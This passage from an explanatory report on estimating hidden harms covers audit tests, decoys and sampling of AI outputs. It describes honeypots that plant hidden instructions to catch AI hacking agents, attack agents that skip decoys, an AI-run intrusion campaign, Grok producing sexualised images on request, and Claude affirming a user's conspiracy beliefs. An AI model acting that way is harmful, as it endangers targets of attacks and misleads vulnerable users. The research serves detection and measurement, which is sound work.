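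The same arithmetic explains why the Instacart test was good at finding the different prices shoppers got but weak at detecting whether one group got high prices more often than another. If 8% of shoppers get a particular price, the chance that at least one of 39 testers sees it is 1 − 0.92³⁹, or 96%. But if the app put one group in the top price tier 25% of the time and another group 20% of the time, finding that difference would take about 1,100 testers from each group, more than ten times as many as the study had in total.

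### Test accounts on social media

A social media feed depends on what a person has watched and liked, so testers learn little from a single visit. Researchers therefore use automated test accounts, called sock puppets, which play videos as an ordinary user would and record what the platform recommends.

In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) used pairs of TikTok accounts to check compliance with a European Union rule against profiling minors to target them with advertisements. In each pair, created for tests in December 2025, one account was registered as 16 or 17 years old and the other as 20 or 21, with the same gender and interest. The researchers used each account to search for and like videos about its interest for a day, then to watch its feed for an hour a day for ten days. The six accounts in the final analysis were shown 7,095 videos, and an AI classifier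 identified advertising in 1,346 of them. More than half of those 1,346 were undisclosed advertisements, which promoted a product without the label that TikTok requires.

The researchers compared the share of an account's advertisements that matched its interest with the share on the same topic shown to accounts of the same age with other interests. The 16-year-old interested in beauty saw 148 advertisements that TikTok had not itself sold, and 136 of them (91.9%) were about beauty. For the other minors, the share was 5.6%. The advertisements that TikTok did sell showed no consistent sign of profiling minors, so Solarova and colleagues concluded that TikTok was complying with the rule.

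That conclusion rests on only 28 advertisements, 21 of them shown to the same account. The result for beauty is much stronger, but it doesn't show that anyone aimed advertising at a child. The account had liked and saved beauty videos, so TikTok showed it more of them, and many beauty videos promote products. To tell whether advertising was aimed at the account, the researchers would need to know how often the ordinary videos in its feed also matched its interest. Either way, a girl with such a feed would see a lot of unlabelled advertising.

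Training an account doesn't always work. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes 25 accounts that researchers trained to appear left-leaning or right-leaning. They checked whether TikTok's recommendations matched the intended leaning, retrained the accounts that failed and excluded those that failed again. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it leaves out users whose politics the platform would have guessed wrongly. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), researchers copied accounts after a shared initial run. The copies began with the same history, which made later differences easier to attribute to a change in settings.

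### From a gap to a number of harms

An audit measures a difference in treatment per test. To estimate how many times the harm occurs, researchers have to multiply that difference by the number of real applications or inquiries. If people with distinctively Black names sent a million applications in a year to jobs like those in the study by Kline and colleagues, a gap of 2.1 percentage points would mean about 21,000 lost contacts. But nobody publishes the number of such applications, and the result may not apply to senior jobs, small companies or employers without an online portal. Even within the 108 companies studied, the researchers sampled jobs across counties, while real applicants may concentrate in a few cities.

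The TikTok results show how much an estimate can depend on which accounts are tested. In ten hours of viewing, the minor interested in beauty saw 140 undisclosed advertisements, the one interested in fitness 44 and the one interested in gaming 39. At these rates, a million teenagers who each watched for an hour a day would see 14 million undisclosed advertisements a day if their feeds all resembled the beauty account's, but about 4 million if they resembled the gaming account's. A better estimate would need a sample of accounts that reflects what teenagers watch.

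The average gap also doesn't measure how many people were treated differently. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose only the applicant with the white name in 953 pairs, and only the applicant with the Black name in 443. The gap of 2.12 points reflects the difference of 510 pairs, but the answer changed with the name in a total of 1,396 pairs. A model with no average gap could still decide many applications by name if the errors in each direction balanced out. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with race, since swapping one white name for another might also change the answer in a borderline case. Testing pairs of names from the same group would show how often that happens.

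Kline and colleagues used the variation between jobs to estimate that at least 7% of the jobs discriminated against Black names. If exactly 7% did, and they accounted for the whole 2.1-percentage-point gap in contact rates, those jobs would have contacted Black applicants about 30 points less often than white applicants (0.07 × 30 = 2.1). If every job discriminated equally, each would have a gap of only 2.1 points. Black applicants would lose the same number of contacts in both cases, but a regulator would need to investigate far fewer employers in the first.

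### What testers cannot imitate

Invented people only approximate real ones. A name can suggest social class as well as race, and Morla and colleagues (2026) call the names in *AgentFairBench*, their test of AI agents that act on applications, a "deliberately coarse proxy". Invented people also have no social media profiles or location data, so software that draws on these, as Eightfold's allegedly does, might give them low scores whatever their names.

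Real volunteers have histories, but no two histories are the same. If two Instacart customers with ten years of different purchases see different prices, a researcher can't tell whether any of those purchases affected the price, or which ones did. Copied accounts help with histories of a few days or weeks. When treatment depends on years of someone's life, an outside audit probably can't provide both a realistic person and a true match.

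Results can also go out of date quickly. Employers contacted white applicants at a higher rate than Black applicants in 12 of the 13 months of the experiment, but OpenAI's models went from favouring white names by 2.12 points in 2023 to favouring Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and a model from March 2026 showed no significant gap, according to Gao and colleagues. Instacart stopped its tests within weeks of the investigation's publication, which presumably helped shoppers but means nobody can repeat the measurement.

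Legal uncertainty and technical restrictions also complicate this work. Kline and colleagues describe the legal standing of organisations that test employers in the United States as unresolved. Automated accounts can violate a platform's terms of service, although Solarova and colleagues argue that European law permits them for research into systemic risks. Platforms can still ban the accounts or block researchers in other ways. Kline and colleagues had to leave some companies out of later rounds because new technical barriers had appeared on the companies' hiring websites. If hard-to-test companies treat people more unequally than the rest, an estimate based on the remaining companies will be too low.

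## Can decoys show how often AI is used to attack or impersonate?

A tester can approach a shop or an employer, but hackers and fraudsters choose their own targets. Researchers therefore observe them using decoys, also called honeypots, which are fake targets such as a server that does no real work or a telephone number that belongs to nobody. Hardly anyone has an honest reason to contact a decoy, so almost all contact is an attack or an unsolicited approach. The decoy logs each contact, even if a person in its place would not have noticed anything wrong.

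Researchers usually express the result as events per decoy-day. A decoy-day is one decoy in service for one day. If 50 decoys run for 100 days and record 10 attacks, the rate is 10 ÷ 5,000 = 0.002 attacks per decoy-day, or one attack per decoy every 500 days.

### Servers that wait for AI agents

Palisade Research uses decoy servers to look for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of an attack. The servers, described in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024), had deliberately weak security and ran at ten internet addresses in various countries. The researchers hid instructions for language models in the text the servers displayed. An ordinary attack program runs a fixed script and ignores these instructions, but an AI agent reads them and may follow them. A human intruder might follow them too, so the researchers also checked whether the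 reply came faster than a person could read and type.

The servers recorded 8,130,731 interactions in about three months, of which eight looked like AI agents. At least one of the eight was probably a person, since the pauses between commands often exceeded ten seconds. The newest figures on the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, cover 16,629,593 interactions up to December 2025. The project classed fourteen as "potential" AI agents because they had followed the hidden instructions, and three of those as "confirmed" because they had also replied quickly enough.

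That is one confirmed agent in about 5.5 million interactions. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post on the project's early results, concluded that criminals had barely begun to use AI agents for mass hacking. This may well have been true at the time, but the share of interactions is a poor measure of it. One internet address made 156,368 attempts, while each confirmed agent made one, so a crude program that tries all day adds far more to the total than an agent that tries once. Ten of the 14 detections also came from just three addresses, two of which were nearly identical, so the detections don't represent 14 separate attackers.

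The count also depends on AI agents obeying the hidden instructions. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Say Shibboleth* that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions, so detections could fall while AI attacks increase. They propose decoys that provide what looks like a valuable password only after a visitor completes an informative task, such as writing a short record of a change. The style of the text helps identify the model. In tests with 15 models, their system identified the right one about 90% of the time. But they tested it on agents they ran themselves, so the result doesn't measure how many real attackers use AI.

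Decoys on the open internet mostly attract attackers who scan indiscriminately. Attackers who have already picked their targets have little reason to visit an idle server. In September 2025, while Palisade's servers were running, the AI company Anthropic detected a campaign against about thirty chosen organisations in which AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who describe the case in a report on detecting such attacks, warn that policymakers lack the data to assess the threat. They recommend public funding for decoys designed for AI agents. They also ask organisations that already run decoys to start recording AI agents, which would probably be the quickest way to get beyond ten addresses.

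### Telephone lines that belong to nobody

Researchers have used decoy telephone lines for much longer. For their 2020 paper *Who's Calling?*, Prasad, Bouma-Sims and colleagues collected 1,481,201 unsolicited calls over 11 months on up to 66,606 American lines. Each line received one call every 8.42 days on average. The telephone company added lines during the study, and the daily totals imply that only about 35,000 were in service on a typical day, so dividing the calls among all 66,606 lines would have halved the rate.

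*Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) reports results from more than 100,000 decoy phone numbers in the United States and dozens of other countries between June 2025 and February 2026. American numbers received 2.62 calls a day each, and numbers elsewhere received 0.016. These rates are too low because the researchers divided by the full period of roughly nine months, but the decoys were switched off for nearly three of those months. Counting only the days in service gives about 4.2 and 0.025, which leaves the contrast between the United States and the other countries the same.

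A rate of 4.2 a day is about 35 times the one in *Who's Calling?*, but automated calls can't have become 35 times as common. In *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points*, Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves (2024) followed one set of American decoys from 2019 to 2024 and estimated that calls had declined by 25% to 50%. Automatic redialling may explain part of the difference, because *Who's Calling?* removed repeat calls made within 30 seconds, whereas Altwlkany and colleagues describe no such step. The phone numbers also have different histories, and some are on more calling lists. Altwlkany and colleagues cite an average of 7.5 robocalls a month per American in 2025, or 0.25 a day, so their decoys received about 17 times as many calls as the average American.

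Decoy networks give more consistent results for the make-up of calls than for how many there are. In 2024 Prasad and colleagues compared two independent decoy networks. On both, about 80% of calls carried a digital signature meant to verify the caller's number, and the most common languages were English, Spanish and Mandarin, in that order. But only 15,692 calling numbers appeared on both networks, about 10% of the numbers recorded on one and 3% of those on the other. Callers often fake or rotate their numbers, so the researchers also compared what the callers said. Only a third of the analysed calls on one network and a fifth on the other belonged to a campaign that both had recorded.

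### When a decoy records nothing

AI attacks may be happening even if a decoy never records one. Suppose each of n trials independently has the same chance p of recording an event. The chance of recording none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. It falls to 5% when np is about 3, since e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. If p were above 3/n, the chance of recording none would be less than 5%, so statisticians take 3/n as the upper 95% bound on p.

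For *Who's Calling?*, Prasad and colleagues looked for "one-ring" scams, in which a fraudster hangs up after one ring and hopes that the victim will call back an expensive number. They found none on 2,949 lines in 35 days, or 103,215 line-days. The upper bound is

3 ÷ 103,215 ≈ 0.000029 calls per line per day,

or one call per line every 94 years. That sounds negligible, but in a country with 100 million telephones it would allow 2,900 such calls a day.

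Even this bound is optimistic, because the trials weren't independent. One fraudster may call thousands of lines in a week and then stop for months, so 35 days without a scam call reveal little about the rest of the year. The count of zero also depends on how the researchers identified the scam. Among the calls that ended early, they noticed 29 numbers in unusual formats that might have been expensive to call back, but excluded them because none had an area code known for the scam. If those had been scams, the rate would have been about ten times the bound. Similarly, if a detector catches only a fifth of AI agents, a count of zero gives a bound of 15/n instead of 3/n.

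### AI voices and scam chats

Hiya, a company that sells call-screening software, used its American decoy lines to look for synthetic voices. Between 10 January and 20 March 2025 it collected 8,455 calls with enough speech to analyse, and its own detector found AI-generated audio in 25% of them. Staff examined some of the calls with AI-generated audio and classed 55% as fraud. If those were typical, about 14% of all analysed calls were frauds with an AI voice (0.25 × 0.55).

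Hiya gives no error rate for the detector. If it caught 90% of AI voices but also flagged 10% of human ones, the true share of AI voices would be about 19% rather than 25%. The 25% also includes synthetic voices that imitate nobody, so it isn't a rate of impersonation. Voice clones of relatives would rarely appear in it, because a decoy number has no real owner whose relatives a fraudster could imitate. The 25% doesn't contradict the 12% in Gallup's survey, because Gallup asked mainly about scams that had worked.

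Many callers reveal nothing until somebody talks to them. Altwlkany and colleagues detected speech in only about a quarter of the American calls they recorded. In a 2024 comparison by Prasad and colleagues, a network that replied with recorded prompts collected 2,325 callback numbers, compared with 247 for one that just said hello, though the first network also received nearly three times as many calls. Prasad and colleagues expect generative AI to make such interactive calls more common, so a silent decoy will probably miss more and more.

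Researchers have begun to use language models to pose as scam victims. In *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) built a system that chats with investment scammers, who may spend weeks winning a victim's trust. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates a system that answers scam emails. Such projects often measure success by how long scammers keep talking or how often they disclose details such as a bank account. These measures are useful to investigators, but they don't show how common the scams are.

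A decoy also can't easily tell whether a person or a model wrote the messages it receives, but people inside the scam organisations can. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of romance scams and found that these organisations already used language models widely. They judged that 87% of the labour was routine conversation that could readily be automated. The interviews don't give the share of chats that AI conducts, but they are better evidence that the practice is common than the wording of messages sent to a decoy.

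### Addresses that reveal who shared them

A researcher can find out whether a company passes on personal data by giving it an email address that nobody else has. *CanaryTrap* (2020) describes using this method on third-party apps that connect to Facebook. The researchers attached a unique address to a Facebook account, shared it with one app and watched the inbox. If mail arrived from a sender with no recognised connection to the app, the app's maker had probably sold, shared or lost the address. A real user who gives the same address to a hundred companies can rarely tell which of them was responsible.

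The technique also works on people who collect email addresses without permission. *Revealing social networks of spammers through spectral clustering* (2013) uses data from Project Honey Pot, which creates a new address each time a visitor loads one of its decoy web pages, so any mail to that address can be traced to that visit. No bank accounts are linked to these addresses either, so a message claiming to be from the recipient's bank must be fraudulent, and nobody has to judge how genuine it looks.

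The 3/n rule suits this method because researchers can choose the companies at random. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen apps led to unexpected mail, the proportion of apps whose data sharing leads to such mail would probably be below 0.3%. But a company can use an address without writing to it. *CanaryTrap* notes that data brokers and advertisers can use email addresses to combine records about one person from several sources. If a firm bought an applicant's details to calculate a hidden score, as the plaintiffs allege in the Eightfold case, the applicant's address might receive no unexpected mail.

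### From attempts to victims

A decoy has no savings to lose, so it measures attempts rather than harm. If AI doubled the share of fraudulent calls that succeed, losses would double but the decoys would record no change. Attempts and losses can also move in opposite directions. According to the 2024 study by Prasad and colleagues, reported fraud losses rose from 2022 to 2023 while calls to their long-running decoys slowly declined.

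Another reason not to multiply a decoy's rate by the population is that offenders choose their targets. Molly Kelley, for instance, knew the man in Minnesota, and he would not have known an invented woman. Decoys reveal much more about offenders who dial numbers or scan servers in bulk, but they leave the number of offenders unclear. In the data from Altwlkany and colleagues, the busiest 1% of calling numbers accounted for 24.4% of the calls, and a single number accounted for 416,015, nearly 5% of the total. If one caller bought more capacity, the extra calls could be mistaken for a national trend.

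Careful offenders also try to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite AI attack agents that skip machines that show signs of being fake. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) describes an arms race in which scammers use AI to screen out fake victims while researchers improve their AI decoys to pass the screening. The offenders that decoys record may therefore be less skilled than those who avoid them.

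Decoys can still prove that a practice exists, because one clear case is enough. Three confirmed agents can't establish a rate, but they are strong evidence that somebody sent AI agents against servers of no particular interest. Courts may also accept such records. Nomorobo's *Annual report 2025* (2026) says the company, which sells call blocking, sued four collection agencies for allegedly making thousands of illegal automated calls to its decoy lines.

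Trends are the other thing worth measuring, provided that the decoys and the method of detection stay the same. Decoys often give early warning, since in most cases they recorded a number before consumers complained about it. They can also help to judge enforcement. Prasad and colleagues found that about 99% of the calling campaigns in one Federal Trade Commission project stopped after the commission acted, although on average the investigation had come 387 days after the first recorded call. (They identified campaigns by their wording, so a caller who wrote a new script would also seem to have stopped.)

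### The ethics of decoys

Researchers who run decoys deceive people who never agreed to take part in a study. Some of those people are innocent, such as callers who misdial or are trying to reach a number's previous owner. For *Who's Calling?*, Prasad and colleagues made no calls, didn't advertise their decoy numbers and ended every recording after 60 seconds. Their university's ethics board treated the study as observation of public behaviour.

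A decoy must not become a tool for harming others. *Email Babel* (2017) studied intruders in decoy email accounts that contained invented bank details. The researchers diverted all outgoing mail to their own server so that intruders couldn't use the accounts to defraud anyone. Some newer decoys break into the attacker's machine, which Pasquini and colleagues consider a form of hacking back and therefore unsuitable for general use.

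Scammers can be victims themselves. Gressel and colleagues report that romance scam syndicates traffic thousands of people into forced labour. An AI decoy that occupies one of these workers for weeks may protect a pensioner, but it may also get the worker punished for bringing in no money.

Telling callers that they are being recorded may also reduce the number of calls. Altwlkany and colleagues played a message saying that the number was out of service and that the call was being recorded, then gave the caller five seconds to hang up. The number of calls sometimes fell to a tenth of its previous level. In the earlier American study, answering with a simple greeting had made no significant difference. Altwlkany and colleagues would like legal permission to answer without the warning, to test whether it drove callers away.

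## Can harm be counted from what an AI system produced?

Anyone who can see what an AI system produced can draw a random sample of its outputs, count the harmful ones and scale that count up to the full set. A decoy, by comparison, records only the offenders who happen to find it. Victims don't need to know they were harmed, so sampling is one of the few methods that can estimate the absolute dark figure. It requires access to the outputs and a way to sort thousands of them with few mistakes, and both are often hard to get.

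### Three million images from a sample of 20,000

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posts its answers publicly on the social network X. At the end of December 2025, users began asking it in huge numbers to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok generated in 11 days. The Center classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Each sampled image represents about 231 of the generated images, so the Center scaled these counts up to estimates of 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that probably showed children.

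A sample of this size can't support so many digits. The 101 images are 0.505% of the sample, and the 95% margin of error for that share is

1.96 × √(0.00505 × 0.99495 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.00098,

or about 0.1 percentage points. Across 4.6 million images, this is about 4,500 either way, so the number of sexualised images of children was probably between 19,000 and 28,000. The estimate of three million has a margin of only about 31,000, or 1%, because it rests on far more images.

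These margins cover only random sampling error. The Center used AI to help sort the images, and if it wrongly put one image in a thousand into the children's group, about 20 of the 101 would be mistakes, which is as large as the sampling margin.

The count also depends on when researchers collect the images. By 15 January, only 29% of the 101 images were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, so a researcher who started collecting that day would have missed most of them.

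### Why the estimates differ

Two other teams examined Grok's images at about the same time. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an article for The New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days showed sexualised women. In *Grok Unleashed*, a study for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) had Google's Gemini model describe 20,000 images and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of them.

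| Source | Period | People counted | What qualified | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Anyone | Sexual poses, underwear, swimwear, sexual fluids | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Women | Images that a model judged sexual | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Anyone | Minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |

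Most of the gap between three million and 1.8 million comes from whom the researchers counted. Almost two million of the Center's three million images showed women, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. That is about 43% of everything Grok generated. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images with minimal attire showed women, which is also 43% of all images (0.53 × 0.81). In all three counts, sexualised women appear in between 41% and 43% of images.

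The two counts differ on images of everybody else, which make up about 22% of all images in the Center's count and 10% in Bouchaud's. Timing may explain part of the difference. Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, and joke pictures of men in bikinis probably became more common afterwards, when Bouchaud's period was nearly over. The Center also included sexual poses and fluids, which can appear in pictures of fully dressed people.

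The three teams' findings on women agree, but this is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because all three used AI to sort the images and similar models may make similar mistakes. Bouchaud confirmed the shares by hand on only 100 images, which leaves a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Bouchaud also did not claim that the collection represented Grok's output in general.

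The gap is larger for children. Gemini classified 2% of Bouchaud's images, or about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire. That is 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of the Center's 0.5%, and the difference is too large to be explained by chance. Bouchaud's 30 include no boys and no fully dressed children in sexual poses. Deciding whether an AI-generated person is 17 or 19 is also partly guesswork.

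Other estimates differ even more. TechSpot reported that a researcher named Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. The detection company Copyleaks, quoted by Indicator, found about one nonconsensual sexualised image per minute on 31 December, while the Center's total works out to 190 per minute. But Copyleaks called its figure conservative, and it covered only the stream of images the company observed that day, at the start of the surge.

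A study from later in 2026 found a share of only about 3%. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March and analysed 50,041 in which it had made an image. In January, X had limited image-making through Grok's account to paying users and said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. The difference between 65% and 3% doesn't show that these restrictions worked, because the 3% includes only conversations in which somebody explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. An image of an invented woman in a swimsuit would not count. Fontana and colleagues also have no comparable data from before the restrictions, and say they can't tell whether the practice became more or less common.

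The count also excludes 1,436 conversations whose images could no longer be retrieved, perhaps because users had deleted them or X had removed them. The missing images may well be abusive more often than the rest. If all of them were, the abusive share would be 5.8%.

### Consent, victims and private images

The Center did not look at the users' requests or the original photographs. The Independent explains that the Center therefore couldn't tell which images were edits of real photographs, whether the originals were already sexualised, or whether the people in them had agreed. The OECD monitor's AI-written entry nevertheless calls all three million images "non-consensual".

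Fontana and colleagues used the wording of requests as a rough guide to consent. In 57 of the 1,526 conversations they confirmed, users wrote as if they were the person in the picture, and in the other 1,469 they wrote about someone else. Leaving out the 57 lowers the share from 3.05% to 2.94%. Neither wording proves whether the person consented, since a user can pretend to be the woman in a photograph, and a woman may have given her boyfriend permission to make the request.

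No one counted the distinct victims of the January surge either. Conger and colleagues mention that Mr. Deepfakes, formerly one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak, or about 11 per person. If Grok's users made as many images of each target, 1.8 million images would show about 160,000 women. If they requested only one image of each woman, the number would be 1.8 million. The forum may be a poor guide, because Fontana and colleagues classed nearly a quarter of Grok's targets as private individuals. That share is very uncertain, since their model identified a target's public role correctly only 52% of the time. Offenders are easier to count because every request comes from an account. The 1,526 conversations involved 839 users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of the cases.

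All these studies covered only what Grok posted publicly. According to Conger and colleagues, X's restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down child abuse imagery, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. A woman can come across an image that Grok posts under her photograph, so the public counts cover the part of the harm that victims are most likely to notice.

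### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Nobody can look through millions of outputs by hand, so researchers usually let a classifier flag the suspicious ones. It will miss some harmful outputs and flag some harmless ones. If p is the true share of harmful outputs, then

flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

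true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For a common harm, correcting for classifier errors often changes the estimate only slightly. If the Center's classifier had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, the 65% share of sexualised images would become (0.65 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ 0.85, or 64.7%, because the missed images and the false flags nearly cancel out.

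Rare harms are much harder. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is harmful, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In a million conversations, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful conversations | 900 | 100 |
| 999,000 harmless conversations | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Of the 10,890 flags, 9,990 (about 92%) are false. Simply counting flags would give a rate of 1.09%, nearly eleven times the true one. The formula gives the true rate, since (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ 0.89 = 0.001.

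But the correction works only if the analyst knows the specificity almost exactly. If the analyst assumes 99% and it is really 98.9%, the corrected estimate doubles to 0.21%. If it is really 99.1%, the estimate falls slightly below zero, which is impossible for a rate. Measuring a specificity of 99% to within 0.05 percentage points would require people to label about 150,000 harmless conversations.

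The alternative is to check the flags themselves. Fontana and colleagues' model flagged 2,643 conversations. One of the researchers read them all and found that 1,117 of the flags (42%) were false. They used a single reader to limit how many people had to look at disturbing pictures. In an earlier, smaller test, three of the researchers judged the same 200 conversations and agreed well but far from perfectly. They disagreed, for instance, about whether a picture showed a real person and whether it was intimate.

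Checking flagged conversations doesn't reveal the cases the model missed. Fontana and colleagues think there were few of these, because in their test of 200 conversations the model found 98.5% of the requests that people had identified. But half of that test consisted of flagged conversations, which made up only about 5% of the full collection. Finding 65 requests and missing one would give 98.5%. If one of the 100 unflagged conversations in the test was a missed case, the same rate across all 47,398 unflagged conversations would mean about 474 missed cases. If Grok complied with those requests too, the true share would be about 4% instead of 3%. A single case is very weak evidence for that estimate, and the number missed could be anything from a handful to more than 2,000. Reading a few thousand randomly chosen unflagged conversations would narrow the range.

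### Counting in private chat logs

Chatbot conversations are mostly private, so usually only the companies that run the chatbots can sample them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave estimates for three groups of users.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
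| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

(For messages, the second row also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.)

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people a week and 0.07% about 560,000. For the first two groups, these figures measure exposure more than harm.

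OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. It says it tolerates some false positives to find enough of the real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. But it published neither the sensitivity nor the specificity of its detectors, so an outsider can't apply the correction or tell whether OpenAI already has. If 0.07% is the raw share of flagged users, the specificity must be at least 99.93%, because there can't be more false flags than flags. At exactly 99.93%, almost every flag could be false. At a specificity of 99.95% and a sensitivity of 90%, the true share would be 0.022%, or about 180,000 people a week instead of 560,000.

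OpenAI also reported that an update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%. It gave no starting rate for ordinary use, so nobody outside the company can turn the reduction into a number of conversations. Judging which answers are unsatisfactory is also difficult. Clinicians who rated the same answers agreed between 71% and 77% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, published a much more detailed study of that company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions, and called this "disempowerment potential". They distinguish it from cases where the conversation shows that the harm happened, such as when a user sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me".

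The sample was 1,499,397 randomly chosen consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and left 110,233. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these on scales from "none" to "severe". It rated 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140, as having severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. An example would be Claude agreeing with a user that her family and the secret services were conspiring against her. In 0.048% of all conversations, users seemed to have actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values.

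Most users who adopted false beliefs expressed no regret. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with signs of an adopted false belief received a thumbs-up more often than average. The logs therefore contain at least some evidence of people who would probably never complain.

The accuracy of the rates is harder to establish. To validate the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same rating in 74% of these 350 comparisons and came within one level in 96%. That is respectable for a four-level scale, but 50 conversations are far too few to test for an event with a frequency of 0.076%. Even if Opus wrongly called none of the 50 severe, the 3/n rule would allow such mistakes in up to 6% of the conversations it rated, or about 6,600. Opus called only 1,140 conversations severe, so it can't have made more than 1,140 of these mistakes,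 but the test can't show how many it made.

Rating errors of a single level matter too, because moderate cases greatly outnumber severe ones. Sharma and colleagues describe about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting reality, which implies roughly 6,000 moderate ones and 1,200 severe ones. If Opus had rated one in ten truly moderate conversations as severe, more than half of the conversations it rated severe would really be moderate.

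Fontana and colleagues could read every flagged conversation and weed out false flags because the posts were public. Nobody at Anthropic could do the same for the main sample, because the raw conversations were kept unread to protect users' privacy. Asking a random subset of users for permission to read their conversations would only partly solve this problem, since people in a crisis may be the least likely to agree.

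Sharma and colleagues believe their figures for actual harm are probably too low. Many people never return to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong, and the study examined each conversation separately from the user's others. In a test, the screening model also missed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. But false flags would push the estimate the other way, and the researchers had only a handful of real examples on which to check the detectors for actual harm. Their belief that the figures are too low is therefore reasonable but uncertain.

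The published interval for adopted false beliefs, 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts only for sampling error, which is tiny with 1.5 million conversations. It also applies only to Claude in one week in December. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of Claude's use. A chatbot that people use mainly for companionship could therefore have a much higher overall rate even if it answered every question exactly as Claude does. Researchers would also need experiments to find out what users would have believed without the chatbot, because logs don't contain that information.

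### Estimating a share without judging any document

Undisclosed AI-written text raises a similar problem, because detectors make too many mistakes to reliably judge individual texts. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, a study of scientific peer reviews, avoids the problem by estimating the share of AI-written text across the whole collection.

As a simplified example, suppose "meticulous" appears in 1% of reports by people, 11% of reports by AI, and 2% of reports in a new collection. The AI share of the collection is then (2 − 1) ÷ (11 − 1), or 10%. This is the correction formula again, with the word serving as a detector that has a sensitivity of 11% and a specificity of 99%. One "meticulous" is far too little evidence to accuse a scientist of using AI, but the excess is measurable over thousands of reports.

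The full method, described in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), uses many words together. The researchers took older reports with known human authors and gave a language model the same instructions that reviewers receive, so that it would write a matching set. From the two sets they estimated how likely a given text x is if a person wrote it, P(x), and if AI did, Q(x). If α is the AI share, the likelihood of each text in a new collection is

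(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x).

The researchers then chose the α that made the whole collection most likely. They tested the method on mixtures whose true share they knew. For reports submitted to AI conferences soon after ChatGPT's release, the estimate was 6.5% to 16.9% of the text, according to *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), which applies AI-text detection to government documents.

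Newer estimates of AI use in scientific papers differ widely. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) compares several studies and concludes that around 10% of papers published in 2024, perhaps slightly more, showed signs of AI use. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) puts the share at almost 90% for papers in PMC, a large biomedical archive, by the end of December 2025. AI use grew, but part of the difference comes from the method. Many earlier studies measured how much more often certain words appeared than before. If a word's frequency rises from 1% to 11% of papers, at least about 10% of papers must involve AI. But if the word appears in only 26% of AI-assisted papers and 1% of the others, the true share is (11 − 1) ÷ (26 − 1), or 40%. The increase therefore gives only a minimum, which can be far below the true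 share.

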